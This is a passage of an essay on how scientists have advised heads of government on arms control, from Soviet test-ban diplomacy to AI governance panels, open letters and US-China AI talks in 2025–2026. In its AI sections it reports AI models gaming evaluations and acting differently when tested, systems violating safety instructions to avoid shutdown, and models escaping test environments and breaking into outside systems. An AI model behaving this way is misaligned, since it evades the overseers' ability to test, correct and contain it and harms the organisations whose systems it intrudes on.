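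In October Velikhov and von Hippel met in Copenhagen at a conference for the centenary of Bohr's birth, and Velikhov told him that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group set up seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. In the early 1960s Khrushchev had agreed only to a few sealed boxes of instruments and hardly any visitors. Bohr had hoped in 1944 that scientists might make the first contacts for their governments, as Velikhov, who had Gorbachev's confidence, was now doing.

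Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepted the offer and signed an agreement with Velikhov in May 1986. By July, American seismologists were recording seismic data in Kazakhstan. The project carried little diplomatic risk for either side because the Americans did not represent their government. Physics Today wrote in 1989 that officials sometimes saw independent scientists as "scouts" who explored technical questions before the government's own experts took them up.

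The seismologists measured how noisy the ground was around the test site and how well the rock carried waves. Both affect how small an explosion a station can tell from an earthquake. The ground was quiet and the rock carried high-frequency waves well, which would make small tests easier to monitor. The data were less useful for checking whether the Soviets were observing the halt, because the stations were working only in its last months. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

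In Washington the offer helped those who wanted to stop testing. Christopher Paine, who worked for Congressman Edward Markey, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that in 1986 the House voted to cut off money for tests above one kiloton. The bill applied only if the Soviets observed the same limit, so its supporters avoided the charge of unilateral disarmament. Paine says the vote surprised even campaigners for a test ban. But House leaders dropped the measure that October, before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik, and the administration never joined the halt. It wanted to keep testing warheads, and developing the X-ray laser required underground explosions.

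So Gorbachev had listened to his advisers, understood them and acted, but the moratorium still failed at the fifth step, as the Baruch Plan had. The seismic stations fared better because Gorbachev could approve them without Reagan's consent.

### Separating missile cuts from missile defence

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev made all the cuts depend on confining the Strategic Defense Initiative to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. If the Soviet leadership kept to that condition, there would be no treaty on any missiles while Reagan was president.

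Velikhov's group had reasons to drop the linkage. They had studied Reagan's plan and concluded that the Soviet Union did not need its own shield, because it could defeat an American one cheaply with decoys, faster rockets and attacks on the satellites. Stopping such a shield was therefore not worth losing a treaty. Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, said much the same at a large forum in Moscow in February 1987. He compared the American shield to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to protect France in 1940, and called for an end to the linkage. Von Hippel and other Americans at the forum agreed.

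On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated them and let inspectors from each country visit the other's bases. The Soviet leadership kept the condition for long-range missiles until 1989.

A few days before the announcement, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political advisers, also wrote to him in favour of separating the issues. The decision came so soon after the forum that the leadership had probably been discussing it already. The physicists contributed a technical reason to stop fearing the American programme, and a politician would have found it hard to make that case to Soviet generals without them.

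### Scientists, the economy and American pressure

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the strongest case for the scientists' influence. In *The paradox of state strength* (2009), he argues that a community of disarmament advocates from several countries had considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defence. The paradox is that they were more effective under a closed and centralised government than after 1989, when they were freer to promote their views. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but one who persuaded him did not also have to persuade a legislature. In his 2023 lecture *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista listed failures and partial successes alongside the successes, and named appeals to the other side's public and legislature as one of the scientists' methods.

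Economic historians would point out that the Soviet economy was growing slowly, that the armed forces took a very large share of it, and that the price of oil, the main Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. Any leader would have wanted to spend less on weapons. Reagan's admirers add that his military build-up, especially missile defence, confronted the Soviet Union with an arms race it could not afford.

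Both explanations account for Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race better than for the way he went about it, which the scientists' advice helps explain. American pressure was already high in 1983, and Yuri Andropov's government responded by walking out of the missile talks. A need to save money does not explain why Gorbachev let Americans put instruments near a secret test site while their government was still testing. And if he had been acting out of fear of the Strategic Defense Initiative, he would probably have kept the condition he dropped in 1987.

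The evidence for that advice comes largely from the people who gave it. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe a project they took part in and say they want to encourage other scientists. They are modest about it, and say that such changes generally come only after long struggles by coalitions. Gorbachev already wanted what Velikhov wanted when he came to office, so the physicists probably influenced his methods and timing more than his aims.

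Meselson and Teller also got a hearing through friendship or standing, and the leaders were receptive because of what they already wanted. Nixon was ready to give up weapons he did not expect to use, and Reagan had longed for a shield since before he became president. A scientist who wanted something the leader did not, as Sakharov had with Khrushchev, got much less from the same kind of access.

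The three leaders differed in how well they could check what scientists told them. By the time Nixon decided on biological weapons, the science committee, the Defense Department and the State Department had all examined the question, so little depended on whether Meselson was right. Velikhov told Gorbachev that foreign instruments could monitor a nuclear test site, and seismologists from both countries could test that claim in Kazakhstan. Reagan's science adviser heard of the missile defense plan only four days before the speech, and the director of a weapons laboratory held back corrections. Reagan also had no standing science committee, which left him the least able of the three to find out that a friend had exaggerated.

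## What studies show about the reliability of scientific advice

Nixon, Reagan and Gorbachev each acted on advice that matched something they already wanted, and political scientists disagree about how to explain such cases. Some think well-connected experts change what leaders want. Others think leaders pick experts who suit them, and that those experts often pass off political opinions as technical ones.

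### Whether experts change what leaders want

The first view got its standard form in a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) describes an "epistemic community" as a group of experts who share certain values and beliefs about causes and effects, agree on how to test a claim, and work towards a common policy.

Haas argues that a leader who faces an unfamiliar technology may not know which outcome would serve his country. He needs to know how the technology works and what would follow from each choice, and specialists can tell him. He may then decide that his country's interest lies in an option he had not considered. Haas adds that it often takes a crisis to make leaders ask for such advice, because they do not always notice how little they understand.

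*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) examines how experts influenced nuclear arms control. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so they had to base their expectations of one on theories and models, which a group of American experts developed. In Adler's account, the group's ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But he also says that the American government selected these ideas as its basis for negotiating, so they may have prevailed because they suited the government.

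Some contributors to Haas's special issue assumed that leaders defer to anyone who offers credible technical advice, while others assumed that they defer only to advice that serves their existing ends or wins them allies. Haas listed several uses of experts that have little to do with learning, such as justifying a policy already chosen, putting off a decision, or spreading the blame if things go wrong. He thought that experts consulted for these reasons could still end up imposing their own views. He also conceded that earlier studies of American policy had found only slight and passing influence by scientists.

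The physicists who argued over the hydrogen bomb largely agreed about the physics but disagreed about whether the weapon was desirable. Haas classes people who share beliefs about causes but not values as a profession, not an epistemic community, and his theory is of little use for predicting which members of a divided profession a president will believe.

Haas offers a useful test of good faith. He says that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Eisenhower's science advisers do fairly well on this test. They favoured a test ban and stayed in the debate, but their own panel reported on how a country might hide an explosion. Teller does worse, since he followed the X-ray laser with another missile defence scheme in pursuit of the same goal.

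Haas's contributors measured experts' influence by comparing what policymakers believed at different times, and in countries with and without an active group of experts. The attempts since 1943 allow only a rough version of this comparison. Eisenhower's change of position after the Geneva experts' report is probably the best evidence that experts can influence a leader, though for the previous four years he had wanted to stop testing. Churchill and Truman heard the case for restraint but did not change their aims.

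Haas concludes from the special issue that networks of experts influence the form of a policy, but that how far states follow them depends heavily on the distribution of power. This fits the record quite well. Bethe's group supplied the distinction the 1963 treaty made between kinds of test, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had political reasons for wanting a treaty at all. The sceptical view is therefore better at explaining whether a leader sought an agreement, while Haas's better explains what he proposed once he did.

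### Political opinions in technical advice

In the early 1960s, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the best-known case for doubting scientists' policy advice. According to the usual summary, he argued that physicists were using their authority in physics to settle questions of strategy, which they had not studied. Leiserson (1965), in *Scientists and the Policy Process*, thought essays by Wohlstetter and another strategist, Bernard Brodie, gave "ample evidence" of how fallible scientific judgement is in policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine made the milder point that scientists' political views are "as varied and impassioned" as those of other Americans.

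Scientists on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate mixed political judgments into their technical advice. When Oppenheimer's majority wrote that American work on the weapon would not deter the Russians from building one, they were predicting what Soviet politicians would do. Lawrence and Alvarez did much the same when they inferred a Soviet crash programme from Kapitza's expertise. Because both sides made such judgments, the fact that they did so does not show which side to believe.

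Wohlstetter was not a neutral critic. Strategists and physicists were competing to advise the same governments, and each group accused the other of claiming expertise it did not have. Wohlstetter evidently wrote a letter to The New York Review of Books answering Solly Zuckerman, the British adviser who had encouraged Macmillan to seek a test ban. Zuckerman had dismissed RAND's strategists as "instant experts" who knew nothing of logistics or weapons, and said their work had swayed public opinion but never policy. The letter's writer called this an old tale that Blackett had told about twenty-five years earlier.

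Political opinion is even harder to spot when the experts agree. During the Second World War, German physicists concluded that no country could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. Schilling (1962) reports in *Scientists, Foreign Policy, and Politics* that some of them later said political considerations had partly shaped this advice. They had obvious reasons to say so after Germany's defeat, and their estimate may simply have been a mistake. Either way, their government had no rival estimate to check it against. Schilling had little to suggest for a leader in that position.

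A leader who told scientists only to answer technical questions would lose useful ideas he hadn't thought to ask about. In 1935 British officials asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy aircraft or their crews. According to Schilling, Watson-Watt reported that they apparently could not, but added that somebody would have to locate the aircraft first and that radio waves might be useful for that. This unrequested suggestion led to radar.

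The separation is also hard to keep up. Leiserson mentions Edwin Nourse, who chaired Truman's Council of Economic Advisers. Nourse wanted to protect the integrity of the council's economic report by distancing himself from the advice the president took, but he soon found his position untenable.

### Snow's warning about a single adviser

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, lectured on scientists in government at Harvard in 1960. According to TIME, he said that even in a democracy "a handful of men in secret" made the choices that decided whether people lived or died. His main example was the quarrel between two British scientists, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann.

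In the usual telling, Tizard chaired the committee that backed radar before the war, and Lindemann nearly wrecked the committee by pressing for schemes of his own. Lindemann later became Lord Cherwell and Churchill's scientific adviser. In 1942 he estimated how many German houses British bombers could destroy. C. P. Snow says that Tizard found the estimate five times too high and Blackett six times, but the bombing went ahead, and a survey after the war showed the estimate had been ten times too high. Snow concluded that it is dangerous to give any one scientist sole access to a leader who cannot check the scientist's advice.

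Snow's account of the events is less reliable than the warning he drew from them. He was only on the edge of these events, and not everyone accepts his version, according to the blog Chicago Boyz (2014). Blackett also wrote about the affair, and his *Studies of War, Nuclear and Conventional* (1962) collects his essays on Tizard and on science and government, but he had sat on Tizard's committee and taken Tizard's side. Even the success with radar owed something to luck. The British expected Germany to try to win by bombing British cities, but Schilling points out that the German air force had no such strategy.

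Cherwell's part in Bohr's story also complicates the warning. He had better access to Churchill than any other scientist and supported Anderson's minute on international control, but Churchill rejected it. Cherwell's sole access gave him much more power over technical questions on which Churchill had no firm view, such as the bombing estimate, than over a policy Churchill had already settled.

C. P. Snow wanted more scientists in government, and Reagan could have used a second opinion on the X-ray laser. But Truman already had many scientific advisers when he decided on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and more would not have helped because they disagreed with each other.

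### Experiments on messages, odds and evidence

Researchers have run experiments on some of the steps in giving scientific advice, but with mayors, officials and members of the public, not heads of government. Historians cannot test whether a clearer speaker than Bohr would have done better in his meeting with Churchill.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues studied how a warning changes as people pass it on. The first person in each of 15 ten-person chains read about the benefits and harms of a disputed antibacterial chemical, then described them to the second, who told the third, and so on. The messages grew shorter and less accurate, and those in different chains grew less alike. The sense of how dangerous the chemical was was passed on more reliably than the facts were, because people adjusted the message to fit what they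 already thought.

Sachs's 1939 briefing of Roosevelt similarly conveyed the German threat better than the physics. However, real channels usually involve fewer than ten people, and a memorandum keeps its wording, unlike a conversation.

The United Nations' climate panel uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90 per cent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from the panel's reports to members of the public in 24 countries. Readers generally took the probability words to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also gave the numbers. An adviser who writes that a danger is very likely may therefore leave the reader thinking it only somewhat likely. Advisers can easily reduce this risk by including a number when they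 have one.

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked participants at workshops run by development banks to estimate the effect of an aid programme, showed them the results of a study, and asked them to estimate again. They compared the participants' answers with Bayes's rule, under which a precise result should move an estimate more than a less precise one.

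Vivalt and Coville found that participants paid too little attention to a study's standard error when revising their estimates. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study finds 6. If the study's standard error is also 2, the two figures should get equal weight and the new estimate should be 4. If the standard error is 4, the study should get only a fifth of the weight, and the new estimate should be 2.8. Neglecting this difference would make it easy to overrate a finding such as the Geneva experts' estimate for underground tests, which rested on a single explosion. Participants also revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and Eisenhower's enthusiasm for the clean bomb looks like an example of this error.

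The most encouraging result comes from Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn what studies had found, and changed their beliefs when they learned it. They also valued larger studies more, which suggests that officials do not always ignore precision. In the other, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

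Like Einstein's request of 1939, a reminder letter is about the easiest thing a scientist could ask for, since it costs little, brings in money, and needs only the mayor's consent. The mayors in Hjort's experiment had no generals warning them that the letters would endanger the country, so the experiment cannot show how much evidence sways leaders who also hear opposing advice.

### What more channels can and cannot do

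Scientists who fail by one channel usually try another, which can improve a proposal's chances. If a proposal had a 70 per cent chance of passing each of the five steps between the scientist and a working agreement, and the steps were independent, it would have about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of succeeding by a single channel. The 70 per cent figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

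With three fully independent channels, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)³, or 42 per cent. But all three lead to the same government, which must carry out the proposal and win over the same foreign states. If the channels share that last step, the probability falls to 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)³], or 39 per cent. The channels share more than the last step, because the same leader has to understand the proposal and weigh it against the same rival advice.

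| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One channel, every step at 0.7 | 17% |
| Three independent channels | 42% |
| Three channels that share the last step | 39% |
| Three channels that share the last three steps | 30% |
| Three channels that share a last step of 0.1 | 6% |

The bottom row is the closest to the Baruch Plan. If the rival state has only a one in ten chance of agreeing, the overall chance of success cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many channels a scientist has. With one channel, the scientist succeeds about 2.4 per cent of the time. Two more channels would raise that to 5.6 per cent, while doubling the rival's chance of agreeing would raise it to 4.8 per cent without any new channels. This supports unofficial dialogue, which aims to raise the rival's chance of agreeing.

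The calculations overstate the scientists' chances because channels that look separate often run through the same office. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition both passed through Arthur Compton and ended up with Stimson's staff, so they were closer to one channel than two. The steps are not independent either. A leader who already likes an idea will find time to hear it, work harder to understand it and discount the objections, as Reagan did with missile defence.

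### The cases nobody remembers

Most of what people believe about scientific advice comes from a few famous episodes, which are a poor sample. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticizes most research on epistemic communities for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. Scholars who choose a case because experts seemed to matter in it will probably conclude that the experts had influence.

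The Einstein letter warned of an atomic bomb and Bohr's appeals warned of an arms race, and both are famous because those things happened. Few people remember a scientist who warned a president about something that never happened. Advice that someone decided not to send is even harder to find. Woodruff's letters about the X-ray laser are known only because he quarrelled with his laboratory.

The participants also wrote much of the record. Leiserson cites Alan Waterman, the first director of the US National Science Foundation, as saying that scientists' accounts of their behaviour in government differ considerably from outsiders' accounts. Velikhov's influence on Gorbachev remains disputed partly for this reason. A fairer study would examine everything a body such as the President's Science Advisory Committee sent to the White House over some years, including unread papers, and count how often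 policy changed.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the Baruch Plan is only one case and warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend learning less from the plan's failure than from how the people involved took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies.

### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe chose nuclear technology because it resembles AI in several ways. It rested on complex and fast-moving science, people recognised its power at once, many thought it threatened human survival, and states were competing over it. They also list where they thought, as of March 2021, the comparison fails.

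| | Nuclear technology, 1943–1951 | AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States | Mostly private companies |
| Secrecy | Heavy, though the basic science was widely known | More public and international |
| Economic value | Unclear, with few sites in use | Already large, in many fields and countries |
| Visible danger | Two destroyed cities | Accident risks that are subtle or sound fantastic |
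| Making it safe | Easier, because a bomb or reactor does not adapt | Harder, because the system may be complex and adaptive |
| Checking compliance | Other states can observe tests and missiles, and the supply chain is easier to control | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a state could strike back after an attack | No obvious limit |

Most of these differences make international control of AI harder. The president who read Stimson's September 1945 memorandum had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, but a leader who hears about AI accidents may have to rely on theory. That leader also hears stronger advice against limiting AI because it has economic value, and companies and users would lose something from the first day of a limit. AI's military value also has no limit, which matters most to the leading state. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate loses little by stopping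 there, but one that stops developing AI may fear that its rival's next system will be worth more than the last.

Because of secrecy, Szilard could not tell Einstein why he wanted to see Roosevelt, whereas AI researchers could mostly publish their worries. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than America and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests were less directly opposed. But the nuclear talks began between countries that had just won a war together.

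Biological weapons are a better comparison for AI than nuclear technology when the issue is verification, since AI and biological weapons are both hard to monitor from a distance. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best case after nuclear technology is aviation, which people proposed to put under international control between 1920 and 1945. Aircraft were already carrying paying passengers by then, so anyone who wanted to control bombers also had to decide what to do about airlines.

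## Since 2023: Scientific panels, open letters and unofficial dialogues on AI

Unlike the physicists of 1945, AI researchers who want international control are free to use scientific assessments, open letters and talks with foreign colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, has used all three. He chairs one assessment, co-chairs another, signs many of the letters and has taken part in the talks.

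### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments there commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio became its chair, and Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, his research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

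According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. Government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and people from companies and civil society then review the combined text. The government nominees may give only technical feedback. The writers decide what to do with it, and Bengio has final responsibility, so a government can argue against a finding but cannot remove it.

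Governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. This delays the text and often softens it, but a government can hardly dispute a sentence it has already approved. No government has approved the AI report in this way. The published list of nominators has 29 countries, including China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. However, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts.

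The senior advisers disagree a good deal about AI. Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, fear that people could lose control of it. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan have publicly doubted many of the larger claims about it. The text does not bind the advisers, since they only advised, but they give the writers good reason to be careful.

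The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. More important for international control, it found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The seismologists who studied how to detect nuclear tests in 1958 had to consider that governments might cheat, but people testing AI must also consider that the model may behave differently during a test. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, and most of their commitments were voluntary.

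Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not say which mistake would be worse. They think AI progress could slow down, continue or speed up sharply before 2030, and in 2026 they added forecasts and more specific scenarios to make this range easier to grasp. This was sensible, because readers interpret words such as "likely" badly without numbers.

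Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the report, and the Indian government showcased it at its AI summit in February 2026. This gets the findings to technology ministers, but someone still has to take them to a president or prime minister.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, took office in February 2026 and serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to press accounts at the time, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the list of members.

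The panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that every government was getting the report that morning and that "we can no longer say we did not know." The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of UN member states, was due to open in Geneva five days later.

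The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report also estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. An agreement between these two countries would therefore cover 90 per cent of that computing power.

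Ressa told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists from different countries have to agree, they move towards the centre and demand the most evidence for the most contested claims. But this process filters out the most reassuring claims as well as the most alarming ones, so the result should be closer to a midpoint than to a floor. She also called the report the minimum on which all members agreed, but according to its disclaimer it reflects only a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point.

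### Agreement and usable advice

Reporters at the launch kept asking what governments should do. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine AI models before their release. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's job and would make its work "very politicized". Ressa said this restraint made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila".

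An AFP reporter objected that the climate panel had also spent years explaining the science, "and it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had given the policy question to the Geneva dialogue, and that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences. He said people who had seen the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries had advised the new panel to keep facts and preferences separate.

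Bengio is probably right that the panel would have lost some members' agreement if it had made recommendations. But the arrangement leaves nobody to work out what governments could do and what each choice would cost. Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised the *International AI Safety Report*, have themselves said that a layer of policy options is missing. A panel can set out options without recommending one, as the climate panel does when it compares ways of cutting emissions.

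A scientific study can be useful without making recommendations. Bethe's 1958 study, for example, sorted nuclear tests by whether America could monitor them from outside the Soviet Union. The equivalent question for AI is which limits America and China could check without entering each other's data centres. The UN panel's summary does not address this question, though its members say that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped.

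Facts and advice were also hard to keep separate in conversation. When a South African reporter asked about urgency, Ressa listed independent third-party assessment, national safety institutes, incident reporting and expert staff for regulators. She presented these as measures the report describes, but a minister would reasonably have heard them as advice.

Many governments worry instead about the AI divide and their dependence on foreign systems. Member states asked a lot about both when the co-chairs met the General Assembly in June. As with atomic energy in 1946, countries that lack the technology want a share of its benefits, and they may see a control scheme as a way of keeping it from them.

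On 23 September 2026, speakers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Unlike the panel and the Geneva dialogue, the Council can bind member states, and any rules it made on AI would limit both men's companies. The United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it can control AI only if both already want it to.

### Public appeals

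Bengio said at the launch in July that he and Ressa were active in policy discussions outside the panel. In October he signed a letter asking for an international body to oversee advanced AI, a proposal close to what he had declined to recommend in July. He signed as an individual, which his own rule allowed. Nixon's science advisers followed a similar rule, but Nixon did not accept it. A government that dislikes the letters may likewise start to distrust the panel.

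The appeals have asked for different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. At the General Assembly in September 2025, Ressa announced a call for "red lines". Its signatories, more than 200 prominent people, wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for.

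A month later the institute published another statement, which The Decoder covered in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. More than 1,000 people, including Bengio, Hinton and Prince Harry, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that could outthink humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for doing so.

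Russell said the statement only proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense". Others who signed it may have wanted a real prohibition. The wording let both groups sign, but it would have given a head of government little guidance, because it did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree about how dangerous AI is, so consensus could take a very long time.

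The letter of 13 October 2026 was more specific. About 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The letter followed incidents in which several AI models escaped poorly isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The scientists also argued that voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord American companies signed in September, were not enough.

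| Appeal | What it asks for | What had followed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | No effect on the industry's pace |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | No agreement, with a month left |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | No ban |
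| Containment letter, October 2026 | An international body, containment standards and a register of incidents | No such body |

Part of the October letter is much easier to grant than a ban, because a laboratory could disconnect a model without waiting for any government. The international body is harder to grant. Days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the Union's AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems. Five weeks after the letter, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

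In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own letter, which Szilard's co-signers had been unable to do in 1945. In September, a group of researchers published a paper on a possible "intelligence explosion". Bengio had explained the idea at the UN launch. He said that companies already used AI to write most of the code for their next models, and that if AI became as good as the best human researchers, each version could design a better successor faster than people could. Some people in the companies thought this might be 18 months or two years away, he said, but he did not know himself.

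The effect of these two publications is unclear. The US and Chinese governments announced talks on AI in September, but the security incidents over the same months had alarmed them both and given them a separate reason to talk.

### LeCun's dissent

LeCun has refused to join these appeals. He thinks today's large language models are overrated and a dead end. In his view, a system trained mainly to predict text does not learn enough about the physical world to plan reliably, so more computing power will not turn it into a superintelligence. He has called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it. He also fears that heavy regulation would leave a few large companies in control of the technology.

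CNA reports that LeCun did not sign the October letter and that he attributes the recent break-ins mainly to engineering failures. This is a good objection to treating the break-ins as proof that AI will threaten human survival, but a much weaker one to the letter, which asks for better containment. If engineers isolated their systems badly, a common standard is an obvious remedy, and LeCun could accept it while rejecting the fears of many who signed. His doubts about an international body are harder to answer, because companies could fix engineering mistakes without one.

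LeCun's forecast of a dead end has fared less well so far. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Bengio told reporters there was no evidence of a plateau, though he added that companies could hit a wall next month. LeCun may still be right about understanding the physical world, but a model does not need that understanding to break into a computer network.

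LeCun gives heads of government advice that conflicts with that of Hinton and Bengio, who have the same credentials. Truman and Eisenhower also received conflicting advice from physicists, and neither could resolve it by comparing the physicists' reputations.

### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists from China and the West have also been meeting privately, much as physicists did at Pugwash. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and later moved to Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Leading participants have included Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. The dialogues share several members with the *International AI Safety Report*, including two of its senior advisers, Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Ya-Qin Zhang, who also attends regularly.

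In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI. They said AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their makers about their abilities. In Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The timing is almost the only evidence connecting this to the scientists' dialogue. The red lines from Beijing were about how AI systems behave and did not deal with the command of nuclear forces.

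A second series of dialogues is a likelier source of the idea that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University have brought together former officials and security experts since 2019 to discuss AI in military use. These discussions may well have made the idea familiar in Beijing. But the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so American diplomats did not need outside experts to think of it. Nobody has published evidence of what persuaded Xi to agree.

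Such evidence may come later, as it did for Velikhov's role as an adviser to Gorbachev. One of the Chinese scientists may have a similar connection to Xi. For now, any claim that the dialogues led to the Lima statement is a guess.

### The talks of September 2026

The AI talks of 2026 came about through trade negotiators. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and The Korea Times reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) that Bessent described trade and AI as the main subjects. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during these consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only in this format, because officials of the two countries had already met once to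 discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

Xi was in the United States on a state visit that week. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House and Trump resisting curbs. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they still agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Chinese officials kept calling it AI.

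Bessent said later rounds might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). This agenda closely resembles the scientists' red lines, and the incident channel resembles what they had requested in Venice. The scientists may have supplied some of the ideas, which would fit Haas's finding that experts influence the form of a policy more than whether there is one. But OpenAI's agents had recently intruded on American and Australian government websites, and any official who read about that could have drawn up much the same list.

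Experts did contribute once the leaders had agreed. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that a Brookings discussion two weeks after the summit took up practical ways to run the dialogue. Bohr wanted scientists to play a larger role by making the first contact.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

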